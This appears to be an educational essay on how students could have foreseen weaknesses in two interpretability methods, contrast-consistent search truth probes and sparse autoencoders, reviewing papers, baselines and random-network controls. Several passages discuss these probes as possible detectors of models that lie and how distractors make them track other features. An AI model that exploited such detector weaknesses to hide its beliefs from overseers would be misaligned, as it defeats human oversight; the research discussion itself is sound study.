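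Another option is to blame incentives and norms more than individuals. *Individual vs Systemic* compared teaching psychology's replication problems this way with placing more blame on individuals, and found no consistent difference in students' trust, motivation or optimism. So there is no clear evidence that students would lose anything if teachers spared individuals. Teachers would still have to name the paper, though, and anyone can look up who wrote it.

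### Four questions of fact

How far a good lesson can justify embarrassing researchers is a question of values. Most of the remaining disagreement depends on four questions that evidence can help answer.

1. **Was the weakness visible?** If a reader could have found the problem using the original paper and the methods of the time, students can practice finding it. If it took new experiments to reveal the problem, they can learn which experiments to ask for, but it would be unfair to expect them to have predicted the results.
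2. **Is the verdict settled?** If it isn't, the class has no known outcome against which students can check their judgments.
3. **Do warning signs separate failures from successes?** A warning sign is a feature of a paper or its reception, visible at publication, that gives a reason to doubt the claim. Answering this requires comparison cases, which are results that showed similar signs and later held up. If there are many of these, students who learn the signs will reject a lot of good work.
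4. **Do learners improve?** Students might understand both cases perfectly and judge the next paper no better than before. A fair test would give them sound papers as well as flawed ones, so that general suspicion doesn't pass for skill.

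## Unsupervised truth probing: what a reader could have noticed

Language models learn to imitate human writing or to give answers that people approve of, and neither goal guarantees that the answers are true. Burns and colleagues published CCS in December 2022 as a way around this problem. The method had to work without labels because people can't label answers they can't judge.

The idea attracted a lot of interest. A forum moderator later recalled dozens of people who had wanted to start similar research. To judge what a student could have noticed at the time, we have to start with the paper alone, without the later experiments.

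### How the method works

CCS starts with a contrast pair, which is the same question written once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". For example, "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two must be true, but CCS isn't given a label showing which. The researcher feeds both versions to the model and records the activations at the end of each.

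These activations differ in two obvious ways. One version ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. Only the second difference is interesting, so the next step, normalization, is meant to remove the first. The researcher averages the activations of all the "Yes" versions, subtracts that average from each and divides by their spread, then does the same for the "No" versions. After this, the "Yes" and "No" activations no longer form separate clusters.

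A probe then turns each set of activations into a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the statement is true. Call this number *y* for the "Yes" version and *n* for the "No" version. Training adjusts the probe to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = (*y* + *n* − 1)² + min(*y*, *n*)²

The first term is the consistency loss. A statement and its negation can't both be true, so their probabilities should add up to 1. A probe could satisfy this by outputting 0.5 for everything, so there is a second term, the confidence loss, which is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is close to 0. The confidence loss alone would not be enough either, because a probe could satisfy it by outputting 0 for everything.

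Suppose the probe gives "Are cats mammals? Yes" a score of 0.9 and the "No" version 0.2. The consistency loss is 0.1², or 0.01, and the confidence loss is 0.2², or 0.04, so the total is 0.05. To get an answer, the researcher averages *y* and 1 − *n*, which gives 0.85. Anything above 0.5 counts as "Yes".

If the scores are swapped, so that the "Yes" version gets 0.2 and the "No" version 0.9, the loss is still 0.05, but the answer is now "No". A probe that is always right can have the same loss as one that is always wrong, so someone has to decide whether a high score means "true" or "false". Burns and colleagues scored the predictions both ways on the test questions and reported the higher accuracy.

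### What the paper reported

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, including movie reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. They compared it with zero-shot prompting, which means asking the model directly and taking the answer to which it assigns the higher probability. Models are often biased toward one answer regardless of the question, so a stronger baseline, calibrated zero-shot, shifts the cutoff until half the answers fall on each side. They used a supervised probe, trained on the correct answers, as a ceiling.

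| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Top principal component | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 64.6 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 76.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 59.9 | 78.0 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 66.7 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 |
| **Average** | **67.2** | **71.2** | **69.2** | **83.7** |

In the headline result, CCS beat calibrated zero-shot by 4 points, 71.2 percent to 67.2, which was surprising for a method with no labels and no access to the model's answers. But the gain covers only about a quarter of the distance to the supervised probe, and most of it comes from T5, where CCS gained 12.7 points. Across the other four models the average gain was less than 2 points, and on RoBERTa CCS did worse than calibrated zero-shot.

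In the most important experiment for alignment, Burns and colleagues tried to mislead the models by putting a series of absurd answers before each question, including a claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS, which reads the same model's activations, rose slightly from 82.1 to 83.8. Most of the other models were hardly affected, however, and according to a footnote, correct answers had a similar effect to absurd ones. The UnifiedQA result looks like evidence that the model internally represented correct answers it didn't give, but the strange format may have confused it without encouraging false answers. Burns and colleagues were open about this, and they also listed the lack of any test on models that lie as a limitation.

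Another experiment gave better evidence that CCS could find something the model's output missed. It used a version of DeBERTa that had learned only to fill in missing words, and moved the answer to the middle of the prompt so that the output at the end should have been uninformative. CCS judged Amazon reviews with 93.7 percent accuracy, against 71.6 percent for a method that used the output. CCS also transferred well. A probe trained on the Amazon reviews averaged 71.8 percent on the other datasets, so it can't have been relying on a quirk of product reviews.

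A reader could have noticed an ambiguity in all of these tests without technical knowledge. People had already answered every question in the datasets, so a probe that detects whether a statement is true would get nearly the same score as one that detects whether a person would say it is true. Only the first would help with questions that people can't answer.

### The simpler methods in the same paper

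The table's third column of scores comes from a much simpler method. For each question, the researcher subtracts the "No" activations from the "Yes" activations, then finds the direction along which these differences vary most (the top principal component). Questions on one side of zero get one answer and the rest get the other. This method averaged 69.2 percent, though no part of it uses logic or probability. Another simple method, which looks for a direction along which the examples form two clusters, averaged 69.8 percent.

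"Missing baseline" is therefore only partly the right lesson. Burns and colleagues ran these baselines and reported the scores in the main text. They concluded that truth must be prominent in the activations, since even crude methods find it. A reader could also conclude from the same scores that the consistency rule explains little of the method's success.

Scott Emmons made this argument in May 2023. He had repeatedly heard researchers explain CCS by its logical consistency, but almost nobody mentioned the contrast pairs. Yet given the pairs, the simple methods reach 97 and 98 percent of CCS's accuracy. These percentages slightly overstate how close the methods are, because random guessing already scores 50. The principal component method achieves about 91 percent of CCS's gain over chance. It also did far worse than CCS on T0, which Burns and colleagues left out of their averages, scoring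 58.9 against 77.6.

Emmons also showed that the two approaches have more in common than it seems. Let *a* and *b* be the positions of the "Yes" and "No" versions along some direction, each averaging zero after normalization. The variance of *a* − *b* is then the average of

*a*² + *b*² − 2*ab*

The first two terms are large when both versions lie far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last is large when they lie on opposite sides of zero, which resembles consistency. So the principal component method rewards something like the same two properties, though neither is an explicit objective. This makes the special loss less necessary, and it means the simpler method does not entirely ignore consistency.

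### Where labels helped an unsupervised method

Burns and colleagues also report in their setup that they balanced the labels, so that "Yes" and "No" were each correct half the time. This is ordinary practice for a test, but it is a problem for an unsupervised method because balancing the labels requires knowing the answers.

Angsten and Hays noticed this when they tried to replicate the paper. In *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, they explain why balance matters to the normalization step. Suppose the model represents truth as +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. If half the correct answers are "Yes", the "Yes" versions average 0, and subtracting that average changes nothing. If every correct answer is "Yes", every "Yes" version is +1 and every "No" version is −1. Subtracting each group's average then moves every statement to 0,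 which erases the difference between true and false.

In practice the method tolerated mild imbalance. Accuracy fell considerably once the split reached 20 to 80 on movie reviews, and about 10 to 90 on a dataset about whether one sentence implies another. The answers to many safety questions would be far more lopsided. For example, the right answer to whether an AI's plan would be catastrophic should almost always be "No". Angsten and Hays described themselves as new to alignment research, so beginners did find this flaw, though they found it by rebuilding the experiment.

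Burns and colleagues also used the test answers to choose between the two labelings, which they disclosed in one sentence. They described a way to avoid this in principle, but did not use it in their evaluations. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one is true and the other is false, so joining them with "and" must give a false statement. The side where the probe puts the joined statement is therefore the false side.

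Scoring a probe by the better of its two labelings inflates some scores more than others. If a probe guesses independently on 400 test questions, its expected score rises from 50 percent to only about 52. The increase is much larger for a probe whose errors are correlated across questions. For example, a randomly chosen direction that gets a quarter of the questions right gets three quarters right when its labels are swapped. The fair baseline for CCS is therefore an untrained probe scored the same way, and the paper did not include one.

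### Any yes-or-no rule can reach zero loss

Burns and colleagues justified CCS by arguing that truth satisfies consistency properties that few other features in a model are likely to satisfy. A reader with a pencil could have tested this. Take any rule that sorts questions into two groups, such as whether the question contains the word "cat". Let *h* be 1 for questions in the first group and 0 for the rest, and imagine a probe that outputs *y* = *h* and *n* = 1 − *h*. Then:

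1. The consistency loss is (*h* + 1 − *h* − 1)² = 0.
2. The confidence loss is min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0, because one of the two numbers is always 0.
3. The averaged prediction is ½(*h* + 1 − (1 − *h*)) = *h*, so the probe answers "Yes" exactly when the question mentions a cat.

The loss therefore gives a perfect score to cat-detection, truth, and every other way of sorting the questions. Farquhar and colleagues published this proof a year after the original paper, along with a more general one. In the general proof, they correct a small asymmetry in the confidence term, then convert any probe into another that has the same loss but sorts the questions in any way you like.

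The three-line proof shows that such probes exist in principle, but it doesn't prove that CCS fails, because CCS uses a linear probe, which can't express every rule, and training might still tend to find truth first. If CCS does work, the reason must lie in how the model arranges its activations or in how training proceeds, since the loss doesn't favor truth. The paper's main argument therefore becomes an empirical question, and a reader could have worked this out in 2022.

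### A check from 2019

Readers in 2022 also had Hewitt and Liang's random-label check, which *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) calls a control task. In part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were worse at memorizing random labels than larger probes that were about as accurate on the real labels. This result may have reassured people about a simple linear method such as CCS.

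By 2022 researchers were disputing the details of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that random labels create a trivial and unnatural task, though it supported controlled baselines in general. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control-task scores dropped when the network had random weights, so the scores depend on the network as well as the probe.

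Hewitt and Liang's test randomizes the labels used to train a probe, so a reader could not have applied it directly to CCS, which trains without labels. But a reader could have borrowed the idea behind it and checked what a probe scores when it has learned nothing about the property. For CCS, that means leaving the probe's weights at random values. In 2026, *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* described this kind of control as a discipline that work on directions from contrasting prompts still lacked, and it randomized both labels and directions in its own tests.

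### Who noticed in 2022

Some people raised doubts immediately. In a December 2022 post that Farquhar and colleagues cite, R. Huben suggested that a model might contain many truth-like features, because language models can play many roles. A model that can write as a doctor or a conspiracy theorist may represent what each believes, and each set of beliefs could be consistent.

In an essay that accompanied the paper, Collin Burns wrote that the paper did not show that researchers could separate what a model believes from what a human would say, or recover knowledge beyond human level. He expected the number of truth-like features to be small, perhaps between two and eight, and hoped that more consistency rules would identify the right one. Paul Christiano, who had helped pose the general problem of eliciting a model's knowledge, replied that matching zero-shot accuracy was not very surprising,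 because a model's activations should contain something close to its next output. He thought the evidence would have to come from how far CCS beat zero-shot, and was more tentative than Burns about what the results meant.

So a careful reader in December 2022 had good reasons for doubt, some of them supplied by Burns, but that doesn't mean most readers should have predicted the outcome. Emmons's point took five months to appear, though it needed only the original table, and the three-line proof took a year. One researcher who later reviewed the work had expected such a simple method to fail, and became more optimistic about simple methods when it seemed to succeed. The Google DeepMind team that wrote the best-known critique had been excited about CCS and had spent a lot of time trying to build a deception detector with it.

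### What Fabien Roger's experiments added

In March 2023, Fabien Roger published new tests on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90 percent accuracy. Roger first added a comparison missing from the original paper by testing untrained probes with random weights. These probes averaged about 75 percent on some of the easier datasets when scored, as usual, on the better of the two possible labelings. CCS still did better, but its margin over an untrained probe was much smaller than its margin over a coin flip. Readers in 2022 could have asked for this test, but they could not have learned the result from the paper.

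Next, Roger trained up to twenty CCS probes in sequence, requiring each new probe's direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. If CCS had found the one place where the model stores truth, the later probes should have failed, but average accuracy fell only slightly. On UnifiedQA, ruling out the first direction lowered average accuracy from 92 percent to 91. Combinations of these directions often also worked, so Roger estimated that picking out the model's real beliefs would take at least 20 yes-or-no facts, enough to choose among about a million candidates. Burns had guessed that one to three might be enough.

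Roger also checked whether the probes obeyed the rules that had supposedly defined them. A useful comparison is a probe that ignores its input and gives every statement the same score *c*. Its loss is

(2*c* − 1)² + *c*² = 5*c*² − 4*c* + 1

which is smallest when 10*c* = 4, or *c* = 0.4. The loss is then 0.8 − 1.6 + 1 = 0.2. Some trained probes scored worse than 0.2 on new questions, so they were less consistent and confident, by the method's own measure, than a probe that learned nothing.

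The probes' accuracy could still be high because the final answer averages two numbers. If a probe gives the "Yes" version 0.9 and the "No" version 0.8, it assigns high probability to both a statement and its negation, and the loss is 1.13. The averaged prediction is 0.55, which still counts as "Yes". A reader could have worked out the 0.2 loss from the formula, but the paper did not report losses on test questions. Its opening figure showed a clean separation between "Yes" and "No", but Roger learned from Burns that this figure used training data.

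In another test, Roger added a few words such as "That's right!" after the answer. This made GPT-J's results much worse when the CCS probe read the last layer, although a supervised probe still worked. Reading an earlier layer helped. But Roger also found that a single CCS probe trained on all the datasets did about as well as separate ones, which supports the original claim that CCS finds something common to very different tasks.

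Burns welcomed the experiments and agreed that future work should compare against random probes. He disagreed with several of Roger's conclusions:

- **Random probes.** If random directions often work, that may be further evidence that truth is prominent in the activations. Going from 75 to 95 percent also removes four fifths of the errors. Burns doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets.
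- **Twenty directions.** When two groups of points lie far apart in a space with thousands of dimensions, many different boundaries separate them. The twenty probes might all sort statements in the same way, in which case it wouldn't matter which one you used. Burns wanted to know whether they ever gave different answers.
- **Test loss.** Burns saw CCS as a way of clustering statements and cared more about accuracy than loss. Since the method needs no labels, researchers could always include the new questions in the training data.

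The second reply is strong, because Roger had counted directions without showing that any of them sorted statements differently. Roger had even found a single direction, the difference between the average true and average false statement, whose removal reduced every probe's accuracy to about 50 percent. Burns took this as a sign that there was only one truth-like feature. Another commenter pointed out that the result might come more from geometry than from language models, since made-up data behaved the same way. To settle the matter, someone had to find a probe that satisfied the CCS loss but sorted statements by something other than truth.

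### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues built such a case by adding a random word to the end of prompts that asked whether a movie review was positive or negative. They used "Banana" for half the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, CCS and the simpler methods judged the reviews well without the added word but scored 50 percent, no better than chance, with it. The 50 CCS probes differed only in their random starting weights, and many, but not all, now separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. A supervised probe could still judge the reviews, so the information remained in the model.

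The result is harder to predict than the three-line proof makes it look. A probe that detects only "Banana" gives both versions of a question the same score, which the loss penalizes. To get a low loss, it has to detect a combination of answer and word, such as "Yes" with "Banana" or "No" with "Shed". Normalization doesn't remove this combination, but a linear probe can use it only if the model represents it as its own direction, and nobody could have learned from the 2022 paper whether the model does. One commenter thought such a direction so unlikely that they doubted the description of the experiment. The researchers replied that the model did appear to represent the combination, and that they had seen this in visualizations left out of their paper.

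Real data seldom ends in a random word, so the second experiment used an opinion instead. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone agrees with, then said at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion, mostly regardless of the review. This is closer to what worried people about CCS, since a model's representation of someone else's beliefs could easily be mistaken for its own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a simpler explanation: the probe may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" matched the one earlier in the prompt.

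In a subtler version, Alice was an anti-capitalist who gave wrong answers whenever a text was about a company. The prompt never stated her answer to the final question. Almost half the CCS probes matched Alice's wrong answers on texts about companies, while the simpler methods mostly gave the right topic. Prompts without a trap also affected the results. On questions that exploit common misconceptions, accuracy improved when the prompt told the model to interpret questions literally. If the probe were detecting the model's knowledge, this instruction shouldn't have mattered.

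The random words affected FLAN-T5, a model trained to follow instructions, less than the other models, and Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before the probes tracked it. FLAN-T5 also gave accurate answers in the anti-capitalist test. The team tried to show that CCS could pick up the mistaken beliefs that go with a political position, but got only inconsistent, inaccurate probes. They reported this failure and thought the model might have been too weak or their code might have had a bug.

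Five of the researchers then said they were more than 95 percent confident that CCS would not be directly useful in carrying out an alignment strategy, and 70 percent confident that the same was true of the wider family of unsupervised methods based on consistency. The evidence against CCS as a detector of knowledge is strong, and I know of no serious defense of the original loss, but the evidence against the whole approach is mostly an argument about what future models will be able to represent.

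### Later attempts to do without labels

Researchers now call this wider family of methods unsupervised elicitation. A related approach, easy-to-hard generalization, trains a model or probe on easy questions with known answers in the hope that it will also work on harder ones. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, including Fabien Roger, tested both approaches on data designed to be less convenient than the usual benchmarks in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026).

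Their first challenge was a more realistic version of Alice and the bananas. They asked which of two solutions to a math problem was correct, and changed one at random. When the prompt included a character who agreed with one solution, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. More prominent distractions did more harm. On a set of political statements, nearly every method sorted them by political leaning, even when the prompt was about whether they were accurate.

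The second challenge was imbalance, and the results only partly fit Angsten and Hays's explanation. When every solution in the training data was correct, CCS did much worse than on balanced data, as they would have predicted. When every solution was wrong, it did as well or better, which their argument doesn't explain. In a more safety-relevant test, the methods had to rank harmless computer commands above malicious ones after training on data that was at least 99 percent harmless. The score was the chance of correctly ranking a random pair of one harmless and one malicious command, so guessing would score 0.5. Easy-to-hard generalization reached 0.87 with a large model but only 0.67 with a smaller one. No other method scored above 0.75.

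The third challenge mixed math problems with political value judgments that have no correct answer. A good method would give confident predictions on the math and uncertain ones on the politics, but the methods' predictions were about equally confident on both. Canavan and colleagues also tried combining several probes and adding easy labeled questions to the CCS loss. Both sometimes helped, but no method they tested was reliable across the challenges.

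The most promising newer method is internal coherence maximization, which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2025. It searches for a set of true and false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another, and it does not train a probe. On small training sets, models fine-tuned on these labels matched models fine-tuned on the correct ones. CCS never came nearly as close to its supervised ceiling. Canavan and colleagues did not test this method directly, but they tested a related one that takes less compute. It repeatedly feeds a model's own answers back to it as examples, and earlier work had found that it produces labels of similar accuracy. Unlike the other methods, it was not misled when comments were toxic but the prompt asked about sexual content. On the political statements, it still followed the speaker's politics when the prompt asked about the facts.

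## Sparse autoencoders: what a reader could have noticed

CCS searched a model's activations for one property, truth. Researchers also train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) without labels, but they want a dictionary of thousands of concepts that the model might be using. Doubts about SAEs built up over about two years, and no single experiment overturned the method the way the random words and Alice's opinions damaged CCS. Some of the doubts appear in the paper that made SAEs popular.

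### How a sparse autoencoder works

A neuron is one of the units whose outputs make up a network's activations. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, call this property polysemanticity and describe it as a roadblock to understanding networks. It is why the obvious approach of studying a network one neuron at a time usually fails. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, give the example of a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

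Both papers suggest the same cause, superposition. A network may represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This can work as long as only a few concepts are present at once. An SAE tries to undo the mixing in three steps:

1. **Encoder.** The SAE takes the activations *x*, multiplies them by a learned matrix, adds learned constants and replaces any negative result with zero. This gives a strength *f* for each latent. In the run that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, 512 neurons became 4,096 latents.
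2. **Sparse latents.** Training pushes most of these strengths to zero, so only a few latents are active for any piece of text.
3. **Decoder.** Each latent has its own direction *d*. The SAE multiplies each direction by the latent's strength and adds up the results, along with a constant *b*, to rebuild the activations: *x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Training then makes this loss as small as possible:

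loss = |*x* − *x̂*|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is zero if the SAE rebuilds the activations perfectly. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ.

An SAE for a network with two neurons could have a dictionary with three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can write the activations (3, 4) as 3 of the first direction plus 4 of the second, or as 5 of the third. The reconstruction error is zero either way, but the penalty is 7λ for the pair and 5λ for the single latent, so training favors the single latent.

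The loss doesn't measure meaning or how the network later uses its activations. If two separate concepts nearly always appear together, one latent for the pair gives a lower loss than two, even if the network handles the concepts separately. A reader could have worked this out from the formula in 2023. A low loss therefore isn't enough to establish that the latents are the network's own concepts, though this doesn't show that SAEs fail.

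### What people hoped for

Bricken and colleagues had better evidence than a low loss. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activation samples from a small one-layer language model. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up only 0.13 percent of all tokens (the short chunks of text that a model reads) but 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98 percent of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron responded in the same way. Removing the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and an SAE trained on a second model with different random starting weights produced a very similar latent.

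These checks go well beyond giving a latent a plausible name. Bricken and colleagues said they had picked examples that were easy to analyze, and they took no firm position on whether networks really consist of such features or the features are just a convenient description.

Others were more ambitious. Anthropic's short website summary of *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) presented the work as "a path to breaking down complex neural networks into parts we can understand". In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed scaling SAEs to larger models as one of its two main goals. If the latents were a model's true concepts, researchers could watch for dangerous ones or turn them off, and a complete dictionary of them might reveal problems nobody had thought to look for.

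### What researchers measured

Machine learning researchers can usually use a method's score on test data to tell whether it is improving. Bricken and colleagues spent a long time looking for an equivalent measure for SAEs and found nothing satisfactory. Instead, they judged the method by inspecting latents by hand, checking how often each was active, measuring the reconstruction error, and testing it on toy models whose correct features they knew.

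Inspecting tens of thousands of latents by hand is impractical, so researchers also used automated ratings. One language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes an explanation, such as "mentions of living rooms". A model then uses the explanation to predict where the latent will be active in other passages, and more accurate predictions give a higher rating. Google DeepMind found these ratings useful in 2024 but warned that they might introduce systematic biases and "should be used with caution".

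Smith and colleagues later gave an extreme example of how an average rating can mislead. Suppose the activations are a list of 4,000 numbers and the SAE has 100,000 latents. Of these, 96,000 each detect one particular pair of neighboring tokens, and the other 4,000 reconstruct the activations in a way no one can interpret. The reconstruction is excellent and 96 percent of the latents are easy to explain, yet the SAE has explained almost nothing. Counting the active latents would reveal the problem here, since thousands would be active at once, but milder cases are harder to detect. The team found that two popular types of SAE had latents that were active on a large share of tokens and often made no sense, and it recommended giving these latents more weight in the average.

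Researchers seldom tested whether SAEs beat strong baselines on practical tasks. In early 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues could name only a few successes, including removing bias from a classifier and stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for searching text. Each success came from a detailed study of a single example, and the baselines varied in quality. They knew of only two negative results.

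Meanwhile, developers were making SAEs better at reconstruction. Kantamneni and colleagues list eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. When they used all eight for probing, the newer ones did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. A student in 2024 could not have known this, but could have noticed that paper after paper reported reconstruction and sparsity but no results on tasks that people outside interpretability care about.

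### What would an untrained network score?

A reader could also have borrowed a test from research on image recognition. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most when a network labeled an image. People often judged these maps by eye, so a map that highlighted the bird in a photograph looked like a good explanation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested whether the maps would look any different if the network had learned nothing.

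In their first test, they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working back, and drew a new map at each stage. If a map explains what the network learned, it should change a great deal. In another test, they shuffled the labels on the training images, trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95 percent of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a network trained on medical scans with randomly assigned diagnoses gave the same explanations as one trained on the correct diagnoses, those explanations couldn't be about the relationship between scans and diagnoses.

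Two of the methods passed. Two others, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced nearly the same maps even when the weights were random. Integrated gradients, another popular method, had mixed results. After several rounds of randomization, its map still showed a recognizable outline of the bird, but it no longer matched the original map on which pixels counted for or against the label.

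The outline survived because integrated gradients multiplies a measure of each pixel's influence by the pixel's value. Where a picture is black, the value is zero, so the map is zero too, whatever the network has learned. The shape in the map therefore comes partly from the picture. Adebayo and colleagues made the same point with an edge detector, a simple program that involves no network. Its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps.

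Ratings of SAE latents have a similar weakness. A latent that responds to DNA sequences may reflect the text, which contains those sequences, rather than anything the model learned. Even a random network turns different words into different activations, and an SAE might recover the words from those activations.

Bricken and colleagues wrote that the latents "could in theory represent structure in the training data alone", so they tested how removing one changed the model's predictions. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2023 experiments also included a control, a one-layer network with random weights, whose latents got clearly lower ratings than those of the trained network. A 2024 study of networks that play chess also found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained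 networks than from random ones. So a student who asked in 2024 whether SAEs would give similar results on a random network would have found two studies suggesting that they would not.

Heap and colleagues asked it again about larger models. They used language models from the Pythia family with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on five versions of each:

- the normal trained model
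- the model as it was before any training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same average size and spread
- the same, but keeping the learned table that converts tokens into numbers
- a control in which each token became a new set of random numbers every time it appeared, so that the activations carried no consistent information about the text

They rated 100 latents from each SAE. In many settings, the ratings for the random networks were close to those for the trained model and far above the control, which scored near chance. On the smallest models, the random networks got lower ratings than the trained model, which fits the 2023 result, but the gap was smaller for larger models.

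A little algebra suggests how an SAE could find interpretable latents in a network that has learned nothing. Most words and topics are absent from any given sentence, so text is already sparse. Write *z* for the list of what is present, which is mostly zeros, and suppose the network's input is *x* = *Dz*, where the matrix *D* gives each item its own direction. Multiplying by random weights *W* gives

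*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

Because only the directions have changed and *z* is the same, an SAE that can recover *z* from the input may also recover it from the output. Real networks also contain steps that are not simple multiplication, but in toy experiments these seemed to preserve or increase the sparsity. Heap and colleagues leave open how much each effect contributes in a language model.

The two sets of latents differed. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In the random models, latents in later layers still responded to only one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore criticize the ratings, which were often too crude to show this difference, but don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. A reader in 2024 could have asked for the control on a large model, but would have had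 to run it to learn the result.

### Doubts published in 2024

At least one reader noticed the missing baselines. On May 5, 2024, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper, each with a probability. Later that month, Anthropic released a paper applying SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. In *EIS XIII*, Casper (2024) compared the paper with his predictions.

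The paper had done three of the ten things, exactly the three that Casper had considered more likely than not. It showed that latents looked coherent to people who inspected them, changed the model's behavior by editing latents, and offered a proof of concept for a useful type of task. The seven things it had not done included finding and removing a harmful behavior as well as competing methods could.

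Casper also scored the paper against expectations. Each accomplishment given probability *p* earned 1 − *p* points if it happened and −*p* if it didn't, so the total is the number that happened minus the sum of the probabilities. The score was −0.74, because Casper had expected 3.74 accomplishments and 3 happened.

Casper had two main objections to the experiments. First, the researchers chose which edits to demonstrate after seeing what the SAE had found. Fixing the list of edits in advance would have been a harder test. Second, they did not compare the edits with any baseline, although there were many other ways to change a model's behavior. Casper admitted that a fair comparison would be difficult, because an SAE takes a lot of computing power before anyone can use it, but still thought one was needed.

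Casper also complained that the paper ignored earlier work on interpretability illusions. A latent could seem to have a clear meaning when researchers look at one dataset, but that meaning might not hold more generally, as a 2021 study had found for neurons in the language model BERT.

Some commenters thought Casper was too harsh. One argued that it was important to know whether the method worked on a large model at all, and that outside researchers couldn't run that experiment. Another pointed out that Anthropic's researchers had been open about the limits. Chris Olah, who led the work, had told *The New York Times* that there were many challenges ahead, though "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock". The paper said it was unclear whether its measures captured what researchers cared about.

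Casper deserves only limited credit for foreseeing how SAEs would perform, because the predictions were about what one company would publish. Casper correctly predicted that a paper wouldn't include a comparison with baselines, but didn't predict that SAEs would lose one, and thought it very possible that they would turn out to be useful. A question on the prediction market Manifold, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, came closer to testing the method. The question was whether researchers anywhere would manage eight of the ten within a year, on a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. The answer was no. But three had already happened, so a "yes" required five of the remaining seven, and a "no" was compatible with considerable progress.

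Casper did show that a reader could see in May 2024 that the baseline was missing. Anyone could have checked by looking for a comparison with another method.

### Does a plain linear probe do as well?

In the first comparison, in October 2024, Anthropic researchers found that SAE latents were slightly better than an ordinary probe at detecting text about biological weapons. Kantamneni and colleagues then tried the comparison on 113 datasets, with tasks such as identifying front-page headlines and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

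For each dataset, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on them. They compared this probe with five standard methods that used the raw activations. The simplest was logistic regression, the kind of linear probe researchers had used since 2016.

They measured the benefit with a procedure called a "quiver of arrows". A researcher without SAEs tries every standard method, keeps the one that does best on validation examples and scores it on separate test examples. The researcher then repeats this with SAE probes added to the options. If SAEs are useful, the test score should go up. Choosing by validation score also prevents a mistake the team had made early on. They had chosen the best method by its test score, which made SAEs appear to win on very noisy data.

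With plenty of clean data, the procedure selected an SAE probe for only 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. The team had expected this because an SAE loses some information when it rewrites the activations. They hoped SAEs would do better in difficult conditions, where a handful of meaningful latents might keep a probe from learning the wrong thing. They tried as few as 2 training examples, class splits as uneven as 95 to 5, training data with up to half its labels flipped, and test data that differed from the training data. SAEs gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions.

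A latent labeled "mentions of living rooms" scored 0.99, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, at identifying English sentences that mentioned living rooms. When the team translated the test sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64. The latent was not active on the French phrase, so it had detected some English words more than the idea of a living room.

Students can learn the most from how the team's own conclusions changed. To follow up Anthropic's result, the team let SAE probes use each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text instead of its activation on the last token. This raised the SAEs' win rate against the standard methods from 2.2 percent to 19.6 percent, but the standard methods were still reading only the last token. The team then built a baseline that could also use the whole text, and let both the SAE probes and the baselines choose between the last-token and whole-text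 approaches. The SAEs' win rate fell to 8.7 percent.

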